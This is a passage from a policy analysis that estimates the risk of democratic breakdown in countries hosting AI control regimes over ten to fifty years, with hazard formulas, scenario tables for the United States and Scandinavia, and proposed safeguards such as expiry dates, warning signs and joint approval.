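Mass unemployment in the 1930s didn't bring down the old democracies. A shock also passes, which limits its effect on a long-run estimate. A ten-point fall in growth would multiply the yearly risk of breakdown by 2.3. If upheaval had the same effect for five years out of thirty, the average risk over the whole period would rise by only about 20 percent. If the jobs never came back, the effect could last longer than five years, and the problem would look more like the loss of workers' bargaining power.

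### What could make democracies safer

AI could also help the people who check a government. Courts could use it to work through thousands of challenged orders, reporters to search official records, and an opposition party with little money to run a national campaign. Since strong courts seem to protect democracies both before and during a decline, faster courts might help a lot. They would help less where agencies disobey their rulings, as the US immigration agency ICE did in Minnesota.

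How AI control powers affect the odds of democratic breakdown depends a lot on who gets the best models. A control regime that reserves them for the government and its chosen partners would deny everyone else this advantage. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing powerful AI among several independent bodies for this reason. A law could guarantee courts, legislators and opposition parties the same access as the executive, but so far nothing in Executive Order 14409 does so.

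Leaving AI uncontrolled could be worse for democracy than any of this. If Scher and colleagues are right that a handful of people would otherwise control the first superintelligence, controls could lower the total danger to democracy even while raising the chance that an elected leader misuses them. A designer needs to compare controls with uncontrolled AI to decide whether to build them, and then needs to consider the risk that a bad government inherits them when deciding how to build them.

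The added risk of breakdown also depends on the kind of control. A halt like the one in MIRI's treaty would prevent most of that risk by holding back the systems that could replace soldiers and workers. Holding office would still be worth more than before, because someone would have to command the inspectors and the chip registers. A licensing regime that let AI keep advancing would be exposed to every mechanism that raises the risk.

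### Choosing a multiplier

The table puts the rough sizes together. Each figure multiplies the historical annual hazard of breakdown for a rich, old democracy.

| Change | AI halted near its present level | AI licensed but still advancing |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces soldiers and officials | 1 | 1.4 |
| Office becomes more valuable and easier to keep | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Income protects democracy half as much | 1 | 1.7 |
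| Job losses cause five bad years in thirty | 1 | 1.2 |
| Growth is five points faster | 1 | 0.65 |
| All combined | 1.6 | 3.0 |

The case for including the greater value of the office is strongest, because in 2026 a president already used control over AI releases with little outside scrutiny. A weakening of the protection that high income gives democracies could have the largest effect, but it is more speculative. Coups and temporary job losses add less. Multiplying the figures assumes that the effects are separate, but they partly overlap, since a leader who no longer needs officials has some of the same advantage as one who no longer needs taxpayers.

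A multiplier between 1 and 2 seems reasonable for a halt. It could be a little higher if governments made much more use of existing AI. For a regime that lets AI advance, about 3 is a sensible middle value, within a range from 1 to 8. The upper end assumes that income above $10,000 gives no protection and that faster growth doesn't help. The lower end assumes that growth and wider access to AI cancel out the dangers. These benefits might outweigh the dangers, but relying on that would be reckless. Most of the increase would come late in a regime's life, once AI had changed how the state works.

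These multipliers apply to annual hazards, so they can't simply multiply the overall chance that a democracy already in decline will break down. Tripling a 40 percent chance, for example, would give an impossible 120 percent. Tripling the hazard means cubing the chance of survival, which raises a breakdown risk of 10 to 40 percent to 27 to 78 percent. That range is probably too pessimistic for the United States, since its present decline may end, in recovery or breakdown, before AI has changed much of what protects a democracy.

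Existing data can't determine the multiplier, because no past democracy held powers like these or governed with AI like this. New data will come slowly. If 30 rich democracies each had a true hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of a decade without any breakdowns would be about 74 percent. If AI had tripled the hazard, the chance would still be about 41 percent. Ten years without a breakdown would therefore favor the lower hazard by less than two to one, and by then many of the decisions about AI controls would already have been made.

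## Turning a yearly risk into a planning figure for ten to fifty years

Designers of AI controls can't wait for better data, so they have to plan with rough estimates. Suppose the annual hazard *h* stays constant. A democracy then gets through any one year with probability 1 − *h*, and through *T* years in a row with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*. The chance that it fails at least once is the remainder:

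cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

| Yearly hazard | Event | Source | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | The US falls below Polity's line for democracy | Treisman's model | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.3% | A rich democracy breaks down | Rau and Stokes's rate of new declines, if one in three ends in breakdown | 3.0% | 8.6% | 13.9% |
| 0.6% | The US loses Freedom House's "free" rating | Treisman's model | 5.8% | 16.5% | 26.0% |
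| 1% | An elected leader starts to erode the checks in a country as unequal as the US | Rau and Stokes's rate, rounded up from 0.9% | 9.6% | 26% | 39.5% |
| 2.3% | A liberal democracy, rich or poor, loses that status | Net losses from 2009 to 2025 in Nord and colleagues' count | 21% | 50% | 69% |

The rows describe different events, so 1.2 and 26 percent aren't low and high estimates of the same risk. When the yearly risk is low, multiplying it by the number of years is accurate enough. At 1 percent a year, this gives 30 percent over 30 years instead of 26, because it counts repeat failures as well as the first.

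The formula can also turn a long-run share into a yearly risk. According to the V-Dem Institute, 54 percent of democracies have had no backsliding since 1994. If all of them had been at risk for 30 years, the yearly chance of starting to decline would be 1 − 0.54^(1/30), or 2.0 percent, close to the 2.2 percent that Boese and colleagues counted directly for the period since 1900. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, since many of these democracies are less than 30 years old.

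### Combining estimates that may be wrong

The 0.04 percent estimate is only as good as the model behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that any calculated risk is really the risk *if the argument behind it is sound*. They were writing about catastrophes such as an accident at a particle collider, but their formula applies to any low estimate:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

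Here *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means the argument is sound. In the paper's example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

Suppose a designer is 90 percent confident that the US hazard is 0.04 percent a year and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 1 percent. Over 30 years, these hazards produce risks of 1.2 percent and 26 percent, so the weighted risk is 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 26, or 3.7 percent. This is about three times the risk under the lower hazard alone, because the 1 percent hazard contributes 2.6 of the 3.7 points.

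The correct order is to compound each model separately and then average the results. Averaging the two hazards first, to 0.136 percent a year, and then compounding gives a slightly higher 30-year risk of 4.0 percent. This shortcut ignores what the designer learns as the years pass, since each safe year is weak evidence for the optimistic model. After 30 safe years, belief in the 1 percent hazard would drop from 10 percent to just under 8, and the expected hazard would drop to 0.114 percent a year. Over 50 years the gap widens, with 5.7 percent from the correct method and 6.6 percent from the shortcut.

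Ord and colleagues suggest judging an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. Treisman's 1.2 percent estimate rests on the theory that whatever protected rich, old democracies will continue to protect them. Its model assumes that risk keeps falling along the same curve at incomes and ages where no democracy has failed. A designer might give the theory a 90 percent chance of being adequate, the model 90 percent and the calculations 99 percent, so the whole argument has about an 80 percent chance of being sound. If it is unsound, the risk could be as high as 12 percent over 30 years, which is still consistent with the clean record of rich democracies. Weighting the 1.2 and 12 percent figures by these chances gives a combined risk of 3.3 percent. The confidence levels are guesses, but a designer who largely trusts Treisman's estimate should probably still plan for 3 or 4 percent.

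Doubt about a model could lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. By the same reasoning, doubt should lower very high estimates. V-Dem's count of finished declines suggests an 84 percent chance that a democracy in decline will break down. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the right figure for a rich country is 11 percent should lower the estimate for that country from 84 to about 77 percent.

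### When the risk changes over time

A constant hazard is a poor description of a country whose democracy is already declining. If each year has its own hazard, the chance of surviving the whole period is the product of the yearly survival chances:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*_*T*)

For example, a backsliding democracy might face a 2 percent risk of breakdown each year for six years and a 0.2 percent risk each year for the next 24. Its chance of surviving all 30 years is 0.98^6 × 0.998^24, or about 84 percent, so its 30-year risk of breakdown is about 16 percent. Both yearly risks are illustrative.

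The average hazard in this example is 0.56 percent, and compounding it for 30 years gives almost the same total. But the average doesn't show that nearly three-quarters of the risk falls in the first six years. A designer who used it might schedule the first serious review for year ten, after most of the danger had passed or a breakdown had already happened. If most of AI's effect on democracy comes late, it could create a second period of high risk near the end.

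### Allowing for recovery

The formulas so far count a democracy that fails for two years the same as one that fails forever. A two-state model separates them. Each year, a government with effective checks loses them with probability *h*, and a government without them regains them with probability *r*. A spell of unchecked rule then lasts 1/*r* years on average. If the country starts with its checks in place, the chance that its government is unchecked in year *t* is:

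*h*/(*h* + *r*) × [1 − (1 − *h* − *r*)^*t*]

Averaging this over the life of the controls gives the expected share of that time spent under unchecked government. The table uses a yearly risk of 0.3 percent and a 30-year period.

| Average length of unchecked rule | Chance of at least one spell | Expected share of the 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| 10 years | 8.6% | 2.1% |
| 50 years | 8.6% | 3.8% |
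| Permanent | 8.6% | 4.5% |

Faster recovery shortens the time under unchecked government but doesn't change the chance that it happens. If an agency delays access to a new model for a newspaper that criticizes the government, the harm grows each month and mostly stops when the government changes, so the share of time under unchecked government is the better guide. The chance of at least one spell matters more if a government uses a register of researchers to arrest its critics, or secretly trains the army's AI systems to obey one person, because a later election may not undo the damage.

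Some misuse of AI controls would also lower the recovery rate. A leader who uses them to cripple the opposition might turn a ten-year spell of undemocratic rule into a permanent one, so recovery rates from past cases may be too high.

Past recoveries were often incomplete. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, studied 25 countries that have backslid since 1990 and found that only four had regained their original quality of democracy. Of these, only Sri Lanka had kept it for more than five years. Six others, including Bolivia, Moldova and Serbia, had begun to recover and then started to erode again. The count understates recent progress, because six more countries had only just begun to recover and Hungary's voters had not yet removed Orbán. It may also overstate the recovery of Poland, one of the four, since Nord and colleagues still put Polish democracy below its 2015 level. These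 cases suggest that a recovered democracy is less safe than one that never failed, whereas the two-state model treats them as equally safe.

### A 30-year regime based in the United States

For example, a US federal agency might run a licensing regime from 2027 to 2056 while AI keeps advancing. The estimate is then the chance that US democracy breaks down at least once in those years, meaning that the country becomes an autocracy by V-Dem's measure, even if it later recovers.

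For a healthy rich democracy, the starting risk of breakdown would be about 0.1 percent a year. The current decline calls for a much higher figure at first. Between 10 and 40 percent of such declines might end in breakdown, and the 2026 midterms support the lower half of that range. The example therefore uses 17 percent, about the middle of that half, and spreads the risk over the six years to 2032, which include the 2028 presidential election and the term that follows.

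If American democracy survives those years, its hazard should fall, though perhaps not all the way to the healthy rate. The central estimate doubles that rate to 0.2 percent because so many recoveries have stalled. The AI multiplier of 3 then raises it to 0.6 percent. The multiplier applies only after 2032, since most of AI's effect would probably come later. Leaving it out before then may slightly understate the early risk, because control over AI makes the presidency more valuable from the start.

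The central figure is therefore 1 − 0.83 × 0.994^24, or 28 percent. Every entry in the table's first three rows is a judgment. The last column shows how much the 28 percent changes when one judgment varies and the others stay at their central values.

| Judgment | Low | Central | High | 30-year risk if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the current decline ends in breakdown by 2032 | 10% | 17% | 40% | 22–48% |
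| Yearly hazard after 2032, before AI | 0.07% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 21–38% |
| AI multiplier after 2032 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 21–44% |
| **30-year risk of breakdown** | **12%** | **28%** | **73%** | |

The total is 73 percent only if all three judgments are at their worst, which is much less likely than any one of them being so. The 12 percent total likewise depends on all three being favorable. More than half of the central figure comes from the first six years, so the 2028 election and events soon after it will change the estimate more than further research on AI's long-run effects. If the regime halted AI instead of licensing it, the multipliers would be 1, 1.6 and 2, and the three totals would be 12, 23 and 51 percent.

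Someone who thinks wealth and age still protect the United States will find even the low figure too high. Treisman's yearly hazard of 0.07 percent, with the same AI multiplier after 2032, gives a 30-year risk of 5 percent. A designer who gave this estimate and the central one equal weight would plan for about 17 percent.

The same central estimate looks milder when recovery is included. If unchecked rule lasts ten years on average, the United States would spend about 8 percent of the period, or two and a half years, as an autocracy. The ten-year average is a guess between quick reversals and autocracies that last for generations.

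All these figures are lower bounds on inheritance risk, because that risk also covers presidents who escape effective checks while elections stay fair. AI controls that began in 2027 might start under such a president. Even if the checks recovered fully by 2032, Rau and Stokes's rate implies about a one-in-five chance of a new decline by 2056, before any adjustment for AI. Designers should expect the controls to spend some years under a president whom the other branches barely restrain.

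### The same regime in a stable European country

Denmark, Norway and Sweden had the world's highest Liberal Democracy Index scores in 2025. A host country like these has no current decline to adjust for. The low estimate uses a yearly risk of 0.04 percent throughout, which assumes that Treisman's US estimate also fits another rich, old democracy. The central estimate uses 0.1 percent and the high estimate uses 0.4 percent, and the AI multipliers of 3 and 8 again apply after six years.

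The low, central and high figures are 1, 8 and 55 percent. Nearly all of the high figure comes from the AI multiplier, which nobody has been able to measure. If the regime halted AI, the central figure would fall to 4 percent and the high figure to 20 percent.

*Global Challenges to Democracy* cites several studies that stress the resilience of affluent democracies, including one from 2023 by Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way. Levitsky now considers the US government authoritarian. His change of view is a reason to re-estimate a safe country's risk of breakdown regularly, even when experts agree it is low.

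For a small country near a hostile power, adding an invasion risk of, say, 0.2 percent a year would raise the central figure from about 8 percent to about 13 percent.

### Comparing the risk with what the controls prevent

An inheritance risk of 28 percent doesn't by itself show that a control regime is a bad idea. The regime might prevent something worse, and an unchecked government might do little extra harm with it. A simple comparison uses four quantities:

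- *p* is the amount by which the controls reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe.
- *R* is the inheritance risk.
- *m* is the chance that an unchecked government would use the inherited controls to do serious harm it couldn't otherwise do.
- *k* is the size of that harm as a fraction of the catastrophe's.

The controls do more good than harm if *p* is larger than *R* × *m* × *k*. Suppose *m* is one half and *k* is one tenth, both invented for this example. If *R* is 28 percent, the controls would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than 1.4 percentage points. The threshold is 0.6 points for the low value of *R* and 3.6 for the high value. If the controls reduced that chance by 5 points, the designer should build them under any of these estimates.

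The range matters more for choosing safeguards. For example, a safeguard that halves *m* but makes the controls a tenth less effective would reduce protection by 0.5 points. It would also reduce the expected harm from misuse by 0.3 points at the low estimate, 0.7 at the central one and 1.8 at the high one. The safeguard is worth having unless the designer is confident in the low estimate.

This comparison can fail when *m* and *k* come from people who already support or oppose the controls. The size of *m* also depends on what an unchecked government could do without inheriting anything. It is small if that government could build the same inspection agency within a year, but may be large if the agency took a decade of international cooperation to build.

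### Setting expiry dates

A designer can use the hazard to decide how often the controls should expire unless legislators renew them. If the chance of breakdown between renewals should stay below a limit *B*, the longest interval is:

*T* = ln(1 − *B*) / ln(1 − *h*)

With a limit of 5 percent, the stable European host could wait about 50 years at its present hazard of 0.1 percent a year, but only 17 years once AI had tripled that hazard. The United States could wait eight and a half years after 2032. Before then, the central estimate implies a hazard of about 3 percent a year, which shortens the wait to 20 months. In practice, each new Congress would have to vote on the powers, which would also keep the decision close to the most recent election. The 5 percent limit is arbitrary, and a designer who feared irreversible misuse might choose a lower one.

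Expiry dates work best while the legislature is still independent. A leader who controls the majority can renew the powers as a formality. Requiring a two-thirds vote would make that harder, but it would also make it easier for a minority, or a president who dislikes regulation, to let the controls lapse while AI is still dangerous. One compromise is to let the powers most open to abuse, such as suspending individual accounts, expire sooner than the power to shut down a system that is out of control.

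### Choosing warning signs before they are needed

People who want to defend a democracy often disagree about whether it is in danger. Somer and McCoy divide them into cautioners, who see no imminent threat and rely on normal politics, and alarmists, who want extraordinary measures before it is too late. They also describe strategic alarmists, who see the threat but mostly keep to normal politics to avoid losing public support.

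In 2010, Türkiye's government put 26 constitutional amendments to a referendum as a single package. Most were uncontroversial, but several helped the government fill the courts with loyalists. Many supporters of democracy voted for the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes".

Overreaction can also do harm. Venezuela's opposition turned to a coup and a general strike early in Hugo Chávez's rule, and its boycott of the 2005 legislative elections helped his party gain complete control of the legislature. Britain's bitter fight over leaving the European Union posed no imminent threat to democracy, according to Somer and McCoy, so a good warning system should ignore the Brexit vote while still reacting to the Turkish amendments.

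Agreeing on the signs and the responses in advance avoids having to settle these arguments during a crisis. The thresholds below are examples.

| Warning sign | Response | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's score for legislative checks falls by 0.10 in a year | Outside experts re-estimate the risk within three months | The score appears months after the damage |
| Officials ignore a final court order for 60 days | New orders against AI companies need a second body's approval | The government denies that it is disobeying |
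| The president dismisses the agency's inspectors without giving a reason | The agency loses access to companies' data until the legislature holds hearings | A friendly legislature holds a hearing that changes nothing |
| The legislature misses a scheduled review | The powers most open to abuse lapse | Opponents of the controls block the review on purpose |

The United States would have set off the first of these in 2025, when its score fell by 0.25. But V-Dem publishes its scores in March for the previous year, so an attack on the legislature in January might not show up for 14 months. V-Dem can be even slower to recognize that a trend has ended. Ecuador's recovery stopped in 2022, but Nord and colleagues couldn't identify its end until their 2026 report. An agency shouldn't restore its powers just because scores improved for one year.

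Court rulings give a faster signal, and V-Dem's experts already report that US compliance with them fell in 2025. But the threshold needs care, because a rule that reacted to a single contempt finding would probably be triggered soon. Forecasters on Metaculus see a 75 percent chance that a federal court will hold part of the executive in contempt in 2027 or 2028. An order that stays unenforced is a more serious sign. If an official tells law enforcement not to carry out a court order in 2027 or 2028, Bright Line Watch's experts see a 43 percent chance that nobody will have carried it out by the presidential inauguration in 2029.

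Even precise wording leaves room for dispute. Bright Line Watch and Metaculus wrote 39 questions about possible attacks on American democracy, each with detailed rules for what counts. Forecasters gave a 7 percent chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign, even though a recently retired vice admiral had already filed to run for Congress. Metaculus mistakenly counted one event as having happened and later withdrew the question. So someone independent has to decide whether a sign has appeared.

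Forecasts can also mislead because the chance of an event before a deadline shrinks as the deadline gets closer, even if the underlying risk stays the same. A 20 percent chance over a year is equivalent to about 5 percent over its last three months. When Bright Line Watch adjusted for the remaining time by assuming a constant hazard, most of the apparent improvement in the 2026 forecasts disappeared.

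### When the watched government controls the response

All of these responses need someone who can carry them out. A president who has escaped other checks can replace the officials who read the warning signs, or order the agency to keep working. It helps if the powers lapse unless an independent body confirms them, because a leader then has to win that body's consent instead of just blocking its objection. But after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a federal agency's leaders may not stay independent for long.

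A foreign partner could hold part of the authority. Suppose the agency could act against a company only if the United States and a stable European country both agreed. Under the central estimates, the chance that both democracies break down at some point in 30 years is about 2 percent if their risks are independent. The true chance is probably higher, because the same AI systems and political movements would affect both countries.

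Joint approval also makes it more likely that someone will block a necessary order. There is about a 34 percent chance that at least one of the two democracies breaks down, and its new government could then withhold consent. Joint approval therefore suits powers over people and companies better than an emergency shutdown, where a delay of days could be disastrous. A US-based agency could ignore its partner unless the partner held something the agency needed, such as half of a cryptographic key.

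The law should also fix the dates for new estimates, so that a government can't avoid an unwelcome estimate. For a US-based regime, sensible dates are each spring after V-Dem publishes its scores and the first months after every presidential election. The law should name the method and at least two datasets in advance, in case one dataset loses its funding or changes its standards. A captured agency could still choose friendly experts, so outsiders need enough published data to repeat the calculation.

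### What nuclear rules assume about governments

Nuclear waste regulators have faced a similar problem, because the waste can stay dangerous for longer than any government is likely to last. For some waste sites, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires the landowner or a custodial agency to control access and monitor the site. But the NRC doesn't allow anyone to rely on these controls for more than 100 years.

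For spent fuel and other highly radioactive waste, *Assurance requirements* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014) sets a similar limit. Operators should keep active controls in place for as long as practicable, but their safety assessments can't count on any benefit from those controls after 100 years. Designers of AI controls can likewise hope that good government will last while planning for the possibility that it won't.

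The NRC based the 100-year limit on judgment, not a calculated hazard. When it wrote its rule in the early 1980s, it called the length of time that people could rely on government controls one of the "more judgmental" assumptions, and it used workshops to help settle it. At a hazard of 0.3 percent a year, the chance of a breakdown within a century would be 26 percent. A nuclear site might still be safe after a breakdown, because an autocracy can guard it as well as a democracy can.

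Nuclear regulators worry that the institution will disappear and leave the waste unguarded. The danger for AI controls is almost the reverse, because an AI agency may survive intact under a government that abuses it. Borrowing the 100-year limit would therefore be a mistake. For the United States, the central estimate is a 17 percent chance of breakdown in the first six years.

The nuclear rules are a better model for handling the period after control ends. The NRC's regulation, as published by FindLaw, allows sites to rely on controlled access for up to 100 years for the less dangerous classes of waste. More hazardous waste needs a barrier that keeps intruders out even if nobody is guarding the site. The equivalent for AI would be technical limits that work no matter who runs the agency, such as a shutdown system that can stop a whole model but can't single out one user's account. These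 limits can also fail, because a government that controls the agency can order engineers to redesign the system. But a redesign takes time and needs many people's help, and some of them may refuse or warn the public.
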